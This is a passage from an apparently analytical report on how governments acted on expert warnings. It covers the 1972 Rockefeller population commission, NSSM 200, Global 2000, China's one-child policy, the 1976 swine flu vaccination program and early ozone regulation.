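On May 5, 1972, Rockefeller and his two vice chairmen presented the report to Nixon at a meeting that lasted 13 minutes, according to the log in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 720-12*. In his *Statement About the Report of the Commission on Population Growth* (1972), issued the same day, Nixon thanked the members and rejected two proposals, saying that unrestricted abortion would "demean human life" and that giving contraceptives to minors without restriction would do nothing for the family. He promised to take the other recommendations into account in research policy and budgets. The report got no further than acknowledgement, the second step on the scale used here.

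Archivists' logs of Nixon's secret tapes, which list topics but not the words spoken, show that he and his advisers connected the report with the November election. On March 30 Nixon, his chief of staff H. R. Haldeman and his political adviser Charles Colson discussed Catholic voters and a possible speech to Catholic educators. The Nixon Library's *Tape Subject Log* lists the commission's recommendations as a topic for that speech, followed closely by votes and Nixon's support among opponents of abortion. Four days later, according to the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 700-10*, Nixon and his domestic adviser John Ehrlichman discussed abortion, the views of the speechwriter Patrick Buchanan, and political opposition. They also compared Rockefeller's commission with one on marijuana, which had just recommended that the government stop prosecuting people for possessing small amounts.

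The same log contains the entries "Support for population control" and "Control of blacks and Puerto Ricans", without recording who said what. But some Black leaders feared at the time that population policy would target minorities, and the entries suggest they had some reason to.

Nixon also wrote to Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York supporting the campaign against the state's abortion law. This embarrassed John's brother Nelson Rockefeller, the governor, who was defending the law. In a telephone call on May 8, Nixon and Ehrlichman discussed an apology to him, according to Miller Center's *Conversation No. 24-1*. Two commissioners later blamed the church for the report's fate. History News Network's *Patrick Buchanan as Deep Throat?*, a polemic by a supporter of population control, quotes John Rockefeller in 1973 on "the very active opposition by the Roman Catholic Church" and Representative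 James Scheuer saying much the same in 1992.

Other evidence suggests that the recommendations would have failed in any year. Nixon had declared abortion an unacceptable form of population control in April 1971, eleven months before the commissioners finished. In November 1971 a Senate committee put off a resolution making population stabilization a national goal for fear of upsetting Catholics, though it dealt with neither abortion nor minors.

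At the end of 1972 a writer in Resources suggested discounting some of the early reactions because of the election. If the election was the main obstacle, Nixon could have revived the less controversial proposals in 1973. A White House task force did look at the report, but Hoff could not establish how often it met, and no legislation followed. The Watergate scandal soon consumed the administration, so the lack of legislation does not settle whether the election was the main obstacle. In January 1973 the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide. Catholic League's *How the Rockefellers Teed Up Roe v. Wade* connects this with the commission, but lawyers had already argued the case in December 1971. After the ruling, Nixon no longer had to decide on the most divisive recommendation, but he still did nothing about the others. History News Network's claim that the government never adopted a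 single recommendation is slightly too strong, since in 1973 federal statisticians began a National Survey of Family Growth that the commissioners had endorsed.

Catholic opposition in an election year accounts for Nixon's public rejection of two proposals, but the falling birth rate best explains the neglect of the others. Fertility dropped from 2.39 births per woman in the first nine months of 1971 to 2.08 in the same months of 1972, below replacement for the first time in American history. In December the Census Bureau cut its population projections for 2000 by about 20 million. The commissioners had wanted this trend, but it removed the country's sense of danger and made their report look unnecessary. Their economic argument was also weak. Several economists they had commissioned doubted that smaller families would noticeably speed up income growth or that population was the main cause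 of pollution.

### National Security Study Memorandum 200

Nixon continued to worry about population growth abroad. In one of his annual foreign policy reports, excerpted in University of Groningen's *Population Control*, he warned of a "Malthusian nightmare", after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population tends to outgrow food. On April 24, 1974, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a secret study of what world population growth meant for American security and overseas interests. Nixon Library's *Resources for Population Control* lists it as National Security Study Memorandum 200, or NSSM 200. Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies wrote it without a panel of outside experts, so it was a commissioned warning only in a loose sense.

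National Security Study Memorandum 200 argued that rapid population growth in poor countries could cause famine and political instability and threaten American access to minerals. It named 13 countries for special attention, including India, Nigeria, Mexico and Brazil, and proposed raising population aid by $35 to $50 million a year until 1980. Its goals included family planning for everyone in the developing world by 1980 and an average of two children per family there by 2000. It also warned that leaders of poor countries might see the policy as imperialism.

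Ford, by then president, endorsed the study's recommendations on November 26, 1975, in a decision memorandum that called American leadership "essential to combat population growth". He had praised Nixon's commission six years earlier, but this time he could act without a vote in Congress or a press conference. The bishops did not know what officials had proposed, because the study stayed classified until 1989. Because the recommendations were meant for other countries, Ford also did not have to ask Americans to change anything about their own families.

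Ford endorsed NSSM 200, but Hoff concludes that little came of the directives, and population aid stayed well below the path the officials had proposed. The officials had an advantage over Rockefeller because the Agency for International Development already had a population office with its own budget and a determined director. That office would probably have continued its work without the study. NSSM 200 is best counted as partially adopted. It got further than the Rockefeller report, though the two are hard to compare because the commissioners asked for much more.

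### Global 2000

In May 1977, President Jimmy Carter asked the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office, for a one-year study of probable changes in population, resources and the environment through the end of the century. The staff took three years, delivering *The Global 2000 Report to the President* in July 1980, less than four months before Carter lost the election to Ronald Reagan.

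The Global 2000 Report to the President projected that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It warned that the world would be more crowded and more polluted if policies did not change, and that food prices would roughly double after inflation. Its staff also found that federal agencies used separate models with contradictory assumptions. One agency might assume plentiful water for farming while another had already assigned the same water to power plants. This may have been the most useful finding, since any administration could have fixed the problem cheaply.

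Carter created a task force to propose remedies, and his officials published its ideas in January 1981, days before leaving office. Reagan's appointees then dismissed most of the Council on Environmental Quality's staff, leaving nobody responsible for the report. The new administration also rejected the report's premise. At a 1984 UN conference in Mexico City, American delegates maintained that population growth did not necessarily hold back development, a view Hoff associates with the economist Julian Simon. Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn had just edited a book rebutting Global 2000. If the staff had met their original deadline, Carter would have had more than two years to act, though nothing suggests that Congress wanted the measures.

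### Song Jian and the one-child policy

Population forecasts influenced policy most in China, where the leading forecaster, Song Jian, was a scientist at the ministry that built the country's missiles. He was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a target. At a 1978 conference in Helsinki, he encountered European work that applied control theory to population, as well as the ideas of the Club of Rome, whose researchers had predicted that growth would exhaust the planet's resources. He and his colleagues then began calculating China's future population, apparently on their own initiative.

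Their model followed people of each age through time. If $p(r,t)$ is the number of people aged $r$ at time $t$, and $\mu$ is the death rate at each age, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial p}{\partial r}=-\mu(r,t)\,p(r,t).$$

This means that everyone gets a year older each year, apart from those who die. The number of newborns is

$$p(0,t)=\beta(t)\int k(r,t)\,h(r,t)\,p(r,t)\,dr,$$

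where $k$ is the proportion of women at each age, $h$ describes how births are spread over mothers' ages, and $\beta$ is the total fertility rate. Demographers would recognize all of this. The unusual step was to treat $\beta$ as a control, as an engineer treats a rocket's thrust, and ask what setting would produce the desired result.

Song's group projected China's population over a century, holding the fertility rate constant in each projection. At 3.0 children per woman, China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. At 2.3, which they took to be the rate in 1978, it would have 1.28 billion in 2000 and 2.1 billion by 2080. At 1.0, the population would peak at about 1.05 billion shortly after 2000 and fall to 370 million by 2080. They also estimated from food and water supplies that China's ideal population a century later was 650 to 700 million. Only a rate well under two could bring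 the population near that range in time, so their argument depended largely on that estimate.

The group's equations were sound but relied on flawed assumptions. The group used a fertility rate of 2.3 for 1978, which a large survey in 1982 put at about 2.7. More importantly, it held fertility constant for a century, ignoring the fall from almost 6 in 1970 under a government campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. The group also treated farmers and city dwellers alike, though farmers relied on sons for labor and for support in old age, and left out how the government would make people comply.

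The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reconstructed what happened next in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) and *Just One Child* (2008), partly from interviews with participants. In December 1979 Song's group presented their results at a population conference in Chengdu, where Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Communist Party school in Shanxi province, argued for allowing two children with a long interval between them. Liang's plan was better suited to the countryside, but Song had the prestige of the weapons program and the use of computers, while most social scientists were working by hand. The government had abolished much of Chinese social science in the 1950s, so few people could challenge his assumptions. Senior scientists and officials passed his work to the leadership, and newspapers published the projections early in 1980. After a series of meetings that spring, the Party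 decided that nearly all couples should have one child and announced this in an open letter to its members on September 25.

In Greenhalgh's account, Song's group turned a population problem into a crisis with only one solution. Critics think she gives the group too much credit. *Population, Policy, and Politics* (2013), by the demographers Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu, traces the one-child policy to leaders who needed rapid growth in income per person to restore the Party's legitimacy after the Cultural Revolution. During 1979, officials were already urging couples to stop at one child, and some provinces were rewarding those who did. Tyrene White's *China's Longest Campaign* (2006) traces the policy further back, to the Party's belief, from the 1950s on, that the state should plan births as it planned production.

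The critics are probably right that the leaders would have chosen strict birth control without Song. But at the end of 1979 the official slogan still allowed two children, and nine months later the Party wanted almost everyone to stop at one. Greenhalgh's evidence for Song's influence is most convincing on this change from two children to one. Tama's test for the Robb–Silberman reforms would require officials to confirm that the projections made the difference, but the records of the spring meetings remain mostly closed.

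### What happened to fertility

| Report | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Commission, 1972 | 271 million Americans in 2000 with two children per family, 322 million with three | 281 million |
| NSSM 200, 1974 | 6.4 billion people in the world in 2000 | About 6.1 billion |
| Global 2000, 1980 | 6.35 billion people in 2000, with fertility at about 3.3 | About 6.1 billion, with fertility at about 2.7 |
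| Song's group, 1980 | 1.28 billion Chinese in 2000 and 2.1 billion by 2080, if fertility stayed at 2.3 | 1.27 billion in 2000, a peak of 1.41 billion around 2021, and fertility near 1 soon after |

The forecasts for 2000 look good, but they were easy to make because most of the people who would be parents by then had already been born. Even a bad guess about fertility could change the total only so much. The long-range warnings depended on later generations, over which errors in fertility forecasts compound. American fertility fell to 1.7 births per woman in 1976, as Hoff notes, then rose to about 2.1 by 2000. Much of the later growth came from immigration, which the commissioners had discussed but not agreed to reduce. Simcox (1998), in *Nixon and American Population Policy*, written for a group that wants a smaller population, warned that baby-boom birth rates would have given the country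 400 million people by 2013. The actual population that year was about 316 million, although the country had not adopted the national policy whose absence he regretted.

China's fertility had already more than halved in a decade when its leaders decided on the one-child rule, and they could have waited a few years to see whether the fall continued. Instead they adopted the rule and enforced it with fines, compulsory abortions and, in 1983 alone, about 20 million sterilizations. Resistance in the countryside led the government to relax the rule in 1984, and many rural couples whose first child was a girl could later have a second. Fertility stayed above two children per woman through the 1980s and fell below replacement only in the early 1990s. The government ended the policy at the start of 2016. The population began to shrink in 2022, and officials now try to persuade couples to have more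 children.

Demographers disagree about how much of this the policy caused. Chinese officials have credited it with preventing 400 million births. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai rejected that figure in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), pointing out that most of the decline came before 1980 and that fertility also fell steeply in countries without such a rule, such as Thailand and South Korea. Daniel Goodkind replied in 2017 that China's birth restrictions since 1970, including the milder ones, had together reduced the population by 360 to 520 million. That estimate does not separate out the effect of the one-child rule.

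In 1985 Liang persuaded the authorities to let him try his two-child plan in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi. Between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, Yicheng's population grew by about 21 percent, compared with about 26 percent for China as a whole, and it had a more normal balance of boys and girls at birth. People moving away may account for some of the difference in growth. But several other rural areas, with about eight million people altogether, also allowed two children, and their fertility stayed low.

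## Swine flu in 1976: a warning acted on within weeks

Less than four months after President Ford endorsed the secret population study, his advisers warned him that a new strain of influenza had infected soldiers in New Jersey and that government scientists thought it could cause a pandemic by the next winter. On March 24, 1976, Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country. The official who proposed the plan had finished writing it 11 days earlier, and Congress provided the money three weeks after the announcement. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine harmed some of the people who took it.

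The fullest account of the decision is itself a commissioned report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Joseph Califano, who became health secretary under President Carter in 1977, asked two Harvard professors, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, to find out how an official without medical training should handle such advice. They relied on official files and interviews with most of the participants.

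### The soldiers at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp, came down with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the camp's senior doctor that the cause was influenza, and the doctor sent him samples. Several contained the flu strain already in circulation, but Goldfield's laboratory could not identify the virus in the others. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta identified that virus as swine flu.

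Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to this virus, which resembled the one thought to have killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919. Its surface proteins differed from those of the strains then infecting people. The last two such changes, in 1957 and 1968, had both led to pandemics, and many specialists expected another pandemic soon. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, wrote in the *New York Times* that week that pandemics came every 11 years. Neustadt and Fineberg later pointed out that the intervals between definite pandemics over the previous 250 years had ranged from 10 to 49 years.

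Blood tests showed that the virus had passed from soldier to soldier. Neustadt and Fineberg put the number infected at up to 500, while Sencer, the CDC's director at the time, and his colleague Millar give more than 200 in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) gives the camp's population as 19,000, so by either estimate most people there were not infected. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill with the virus. Investigators looked for more cases elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad, and by early March they had found no other spread between people.

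### Eleven days in March

On March 10 David Sencer, the CDC's director, convened the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a standing panel of outside experts whose members he largely chose. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs. They had just finished making the next winter's vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters, so the government had to order a swine flu vaccine almost at once if it wanted one by the fall.

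Nobody on the committee thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Most members privately put it between 2 and 20 percent, as they later told Neustadt and Fineberg, but none gave a number at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would make them switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to storing the vaccine. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered him. Sencer had already discussed storage with his staff and rejected it. People need about two weeks to develop immunity after a shot, and his staff feared that air travelers would spread the virus across the country before vaccinators could catch up.

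Sencer finished his memorandum on March 13. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, cited the deaths of 1918–19 among his opening facts, and described the situation as "go or no go". He offered four options: do nothing, buy vaccine and leave people to get it through the usual channels, run a purely governmental program, or combine public and private efforts to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He recommended the combined program, at an estimated cost of $134 million.

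The stated danger grew as the warning moved up through the government. Health secretary David Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was and was told that the probability was unknown. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". No scientist on the committee had projected anything like that. Mathews later explained that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to justify the expense.

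Ford discussed the plan with his advisers on March 22. Several told him that it could only hurt him in an election year, since people would blame him for wasting money if the flu did not spread and for bungling the response if it did. But one adviser recalled thinking that the memorandum was "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford refused. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, would not give Ford a probability, though he once mentioned "one to 99". Someone raised the supply of eggs for making the vaccine, which the secretary of agriculture had already promised would be adequate.

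Ford wanted to hear from scientists himself, so on March 24 his staff brought a group of them to the White House. It included Kilbourne and the rival developers of the polio vaccines, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, but not Alexander. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the plan. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to see anyone with doubts privately in the Oval Office. Many of the guests assumed that he had already decided and that the meeting was for show, and one later regretted keeping quiet. Ford went straight to the press room with Salk and Sabin and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". He signed the appropriation on April 15.

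Sencer's warning had nearly every advantage that the automation and population commissioners lacked. The remedy already existed and cost about a fifteenth of what the automation commissioners had wanted for public jobs. Sencer ran the agency that would organize the work, and the egg supply set a deadline that nobody in the White House could dispute. But his warning reached the White House so directly that no one outside the influenza field had time to examine his reasoning.

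### Children, insurers and Legionnaires' disease

Field trials in June showed that a single dose did not work well for people under 18. One type of vaccine gave many children sore arms or fevers, and the other did not protect them. By the time researchers had settled on two doses of the milder type, there was only enough vaccine for about one child in twelve.

At a meeting that month, Sabin changed his position. No further outbreak had appeared, even in the southern hemisphere, where winter was beginning. He proposed storing the vaccine and training local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two if the virus returned. The panel sided with Sencer, whose staff replied that a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two months, while most vaccination programs took two to three months to complete.

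Within days the manufacturers lost their liability insurance. The insurers worried less about the vaccine's safety than about the cost of defending many lawsuits, even baseless ones, over 200 million doses. The manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine without insurance, and Congress showed little interest in helping either industry. At the start of August, newspapers reported that men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia were dying of an unknown respiratory disease. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. The CDC ruled it out on August 5, but by then Congress was already acting. On August 12 Ford signed a law under which people harmed by the vaccine would make their claims against the federal government instead of the manufacturers. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window unusually well, because officials already had a draft remedy when an unrelated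 disease caused alarm.

### The vaccinations and the halt

Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died soon after getting shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended their programs. Investigators found no connection with the vaccine, and most of the states soon resumed. The program vaccinated more than 40 million civilians in eleven weeks, twice as many as had ever received flu shots in one season. (Sencer and Millar give a total of 45 million.) Coverage ranged from about 80 percent of adults in some small states to 10 percent or less elsewhere.

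In late November a health official in Minnesota reported a patient who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. CDC investigators compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people in eleven states, and on December 16 Ford agreed to suspend the program. By January the CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times as likely, with an added risk of about 1 in 105,000 and a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, those rates imply somewhat fewer than 400 extra cases and about 20 deaths.

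Doctors found only a handful of swine flu cases during these months, most in people who had contact with pigs. The preparedness paradox cannot explain this, because the virus did not spread abroad either, where governments had prepared less. Britain had planned only for high-risk groups and a small stockpile, and most other governments did less than that. In this report's terms, the warning was a false alarm.

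### What Neustadt and Fineberg found

Neustadt and Fineberg rejected the common suspicion that Ford had acted for electoral reasons. They mainly criticized how the experts had presented their uncertainty. Ford heard that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, but he never learned that most of the committee's members would have bet heavily against one. Neustadt and Fineberg argued that putting a number on the probability would have led the experts to compare their reasons, because anyone who said 2 percent would have had to explain the difference to a colleague who said 20. It would also have separated the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Sencer and Cooper were proud of withholding numbers, which they considered unscientific, but some of the scientists reluctantly gave estimates to a colleague who was writing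 an academic paper.

The wording also made the advice hard to revise. On July 19 Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week, but the March advice had given no estimate that could be lowered.

Neustadt and Fineberg also found that Sencer had combined several decisions into one. The egg supply required a quick decision about manufacturing, but the decision to vaccinate could have waited because nobody could receive a shot before summer. Officials also had not set a point at which to reconsider the program. The southern winter was a natural interim test, but no official had said in advance what an absence of outbreaks there would mean for the program. Neustadt and Fineberg proposed that officials ask a version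 of Alexander's question before committing themselves: what evidence, by what date, would make them change course, and what would they do instead?

### Why making vaccine and giving it are separate decisions

A small calculation shows what the bundling cost. The figures are invented, apart from the $100 million that Sencer estimated for buying vaccine.

Suppose the chance of a pandemic in March is 10 percent, and a pandemic would do $5 billion of damage if nobody were vaccinated. Giving everyone the vaccine costs another $100 million for clinics, side effects and neglected work on other diseases. Vaccinating everyone in advance prevents 60 percent of the damage. Storing the vaccine until the first outbreak prevents 40 percent, because some people fall ill before they are protected.

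Let $p$ be the chance of a pandemic, $V$ the cost of vaccinating everyone and $G$ the extra damage prevented by starting early, here 20 percent of $5 billion, or $1 billion. Vaccinating in advance beats storing when

$$(1-p)\,V < p\,G,$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 9 percent. Making the vaccine and storing it beats doing nothing when $p$ is above about 5 percent. If the chance is 7 percent, the government should therefore make the vaccine and keep it in the refrigerator.

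The estimated chance also changes over time. Suppose officials will have watched the southern winter by September. Nine times out of ten they will see no outbreaks and lower their estimate to 2 percent, and one time in ten they will see outbreaks and raise it to 82 percent. These average to the original 10 percent. At 2 percent, storing the vaccine has an expected cost of $62 million from then on, against $140 million for vaccinating everyone. At 82 percent, vaccinating is far cheaper.

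| Plan chosen in March | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Make no vaccine | $500 million |
| Make it and store it until an outbreak | $410 million |
| Make it and commit to vaccinating everyone | $400 million |
| Make it and decide in September | $330 million |

In this example, committing in March is slightly better than storing the vaccine, so an adviser comparing only those two plans would have recommended Sencer's. Setting a date to reconsider the decision saves a further $70 million.

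### The case for acting

Sencer and Millar, who ran the vaccination program, still thought in 2006 that the government had been right to put protection first. They argued that it was better to overreact because the cost of an unnecessary campaign was small and the cost of a pandemic could be enormous. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, also defended vaccinating at once instead of storing the vaccine, given what scientists knew at the time.

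The case for vaccinating everyone was stronger than the program's reputation suggests, because doing so would have been better than doing nothing even if a severe pandemic was very unlikely. Neustadt and Fineberg thought some committee members may have had in mind a 2 percent chance that the virus would spread and a separate 2 percent chance that it would be as severe as the 1918 flu, which makes a combined chance of 1 in 2,500. If such a pandemic would have killed a million Americans, as Mathews feared, the expected toll was 400 deaths. Giving everyone a vaccine that was 60 to 80 percent effective would have prevented 240 to 320 of those deaths and caused about 100 from Guillain-Barré syndrome.

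But the alternative was to stockpile the vaccine, and whether that was better depended on how many more people would die because of the delay. If a stockpile could have saved two-thirds as many people, as in the example above, vaccinating in advance would have saved only about 80 to 110 more, roughly as many as the side effect would have killed. Sencer's staff thought a delay would be disastrous, but one state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks. Nobody tested either claim. By the fall the odds of a pandemic had dropped further, which weakened the case for going ahead.

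The defenders' accounts of how the comparison with 1918 arose also conflict with the record. Sencer and Millar wrote that the CDC had deliberately played it down and that a member of Mathews's staff had introduced it. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virus laboratories, recalled that nobody at the committee meeting had equated the new virus with the 1918 virus (Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*). Dowdle may be right about the meeting, but Sencer himself gave the 1918 death toll in a memorandum three days later.

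### Trust in later warnings

Neustadt and Fineberg believed that the episode had damaged the CDC's credibility, and that people would accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. Their evidence came mostly from Washington. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had "lost its innocence". In 1978, when the Carter administration asked Congress for money to vaccinate people at high risk from influenza, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a program from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". Califano had announced in February 1977 that he wanted to replace Sencer as director, and Sencer's deputy, William Foege, took over that April.

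They were much less sure about the effect on the general public. They thought it had probably been small, and possibly favorable, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information. Polls showed fewer people intending to get the shot after the Pittsburgh deaths, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a different warning.

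Officials kept listening to experts. Two months after the halt, Califano released, for high-risk groups, the stored vaccine that also covered the ordinary winter strain. He made the decision at an open meeting that included outside experts, and newspapers praised him for it. By the end of 1977, CDC staff were drawing up plans for the next pandemic. When a new swine flu appeared in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described the government's "overwrought reaction" of 1976 and raised the question of whether officials would repeat their mistakes.

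## Ozone: from the first warning in 1974 to the Montreal Protocol

In the summer of 1976, while Ford's health officials were preparing to vaccinate the country against swine flu, other agencies were waiting to hear whether spray cans were damaging the ozone layer. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A small amount of it in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometers up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The suspected cause of the damage was chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, a family of cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic chemicals. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam, industrial cleaning and aerosol cans.

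Governments acted on the ozone warnings twice. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, and in 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production. Both times, nobody had yet shown that the ozone layer was thinning over the places where most people live. Between the two decisions, American government advisers published their most alarming estimate of ozone loss, and no new controls followed.

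### How CFCs destroy ozone

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happens to CFCs. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. In *Nature* in June 1974 they concluded that the molecules drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each free chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts in a loop:

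$$\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_3}\rightarrow\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O}\rightarrow\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, it passes that atom to a loose oxygen atom and is free again. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle many thousands of times before it leaves the stratosphere. Two other scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had described the chlorine reactions a year earlier while studying rocket exhaust. But they thought very little free chlorine existed at that height, as Richard Benedick, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005).

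Some CFCs survive for more than a century, so ozone would keep thinning long after factories stopped making them. Waiting for measurable damage would commit governments to much more of it. But the theory could be tested sooner. If chlorine was destroying ozone, the stratosphere had to contain chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of the first reaction, and balloon-borne instruments found it in 1976. This showed that the catalytic cycle was occurring, but not how much ozone the world would lose.

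### The task force and the Academy

No official had asked Molina and Rowland for their paper, but Congress held hearings on it within months. In January 1975 the Ford administration set up a task force of federal agencies, which reported that June. The task force found the concern legitimate and thought the government would have to restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed that concern. It left the scientific verdict to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body chartered by Congress to advise the government. The Academy was already studying the question, and if it confirmed the danger, the task force wanted rules to take effect by January 1978.

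The task force had named who would judge the evidence, what finding would trigger action and when the rules should start. Without those terms, the problem could easily have been shelved. Neustadt and Fineberg later wished that the swine flu planners had set similar terms.

The Academy needed longer than expected. Early in 1976 Rowland and Molina themselves pointed out that some chlorine might be locked up in chlorine nitrate, and the first calculations to include this sharply reduced the predicted ozone loss. When the Academy's panels reported in September, they estimated that if the world kept releasing CFCs at the current rate, it would eventually lose about 7 percent of its ozone, with a plausible range of 2 to 20 percent. They thought some regulation was almost certainly necessary but advised the government that it could wait up to two years for better data. *The New York Times* reported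 that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while *The Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

In October 1976, rather than wait, Ford's head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase CFCs out of spray cans, arguing that the benefit was negligible and the possible harm catastrophic. In March 1978, under Carter, the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the final rules, slightly behind the task force's timetable. The rules count as step 4, law or budget, on the scale used here.

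### Why the government banned spray cans and nothing else

Aerosols accounted for around half of American CFC use, and few of them were essential. Hydrocarbon gases such as butane could propel most of the same products and cost less, and deodorant also came in sticks and pump bottles. The market began to change before federal regulation took effect. The company that made Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in 1975, and Oregon passed its own ban the same year. Consumers also bought fewer spray cans, so by 1978 many manufacturers were defending a product whose sales had already dropped.

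The other half was much harder because refrigerators, car air conditioners, insulating foam and electronics cleaning depended on CFCs, and no chemical company was selling a replacement. Dozens of industries would have had to redesign their equipment. The ban on spray cans also let the public think that the government had dealt with the problem. World production of the two main CFCs fell for some years, then climbed back to about its 1974 level by the mid-1980s as other uses grew.

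Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted aerosols. The European Community asked its members to cut aerosol use by 30 percent and froze production capacity, but its factories had so much spare capacity that output could still grow for years.

### The Academy's changing estimates

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss from continued use had risen from 7.5 percent in 1976 to 16.5 percent, half of it within 30 years. The same article mentioned a British government report that described such figures as of doubtful significance because scientists understood the process too poorly. After that, the estimates of ozone loss fell.

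| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss if emissions stayed constant | What the American government did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent | Banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 |
| 1979 | 16.5 percent | EPA announced in 1980 that it was considering wider rules, then issued none |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent | No new controls |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent | Signed the Montreal Protocol three years later |

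These changes all came from revisions to the models, not from measurements of ozone loss. The models combined more than a hundred chemical reactions, and chemists kept remeasuring how fast those reactions ran. A new value for a single reaction in 1977 accounted for much of the rise, and later laboratory work reversed it. By 1984 the models also included other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, that offset part of the damage.

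All four estimates lie within the range of 2 to 20 percent that the Academy gave in 1976, so an official who had paid attention to the range had little reason to be surprised. But most people remembered the central figure, so each new report made it seem that the scientists had changed their minds. The calculations assumed that emissions would stay constant, but by the mid-1980s they were growing again.

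In October 1980 EPA gave notice that it might regulate other uses of CFCs. It said that continued emissions were a significant and growing threat to human health and that substantial cuts were the only acceptable long-term strategy. A month later Ronald Reagan won the election, and his appointees at EPA, who wanted to reduce regulation, did not act on the proposal. EPA later justified the delay by pointing out that newer research had superseded the science in the notice. This was true, but it cannot explain why the delay began, because the Academy did not lower its estimate of ozone loss until 1982.

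### What changed in 1985 and 1986

In March 1985, twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research but did not agree to limit any chemical. The United States wanted other countries to adopt its ban on aerosols, while the European Community wanted them to adopt its cap on production capacity. The signatories left the dispute to a later protocol, which they hoped to finish by 1987.

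Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast. Every spring, the ozone overhead dropped far below its former level, and by 1984 the October values were about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. According to Benedick, the group had hesitated to publish because the numbers seemed too fantastic, and computers had automatically rejected satellite readings that would have shown the same thing. NASA scientists have since said that the software only flagged those readings and that they were already checking them. Satellite data soon confirmed that the ozone hole was the size of the continent.

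No model had predicted the ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, others the sun's activity or changes in the winds, and nobody could yet settle the question. The negotiators therefore agreed to leave the hole out of their deliberations. In May 1987 the EPA administrator, Lee Thomas, was preparing to tell a Senate committee that his agency's decisions so far assumed that too little was known about the cause of the hole. His draft testimony is in *330*, a folder of White House papers on ozone at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

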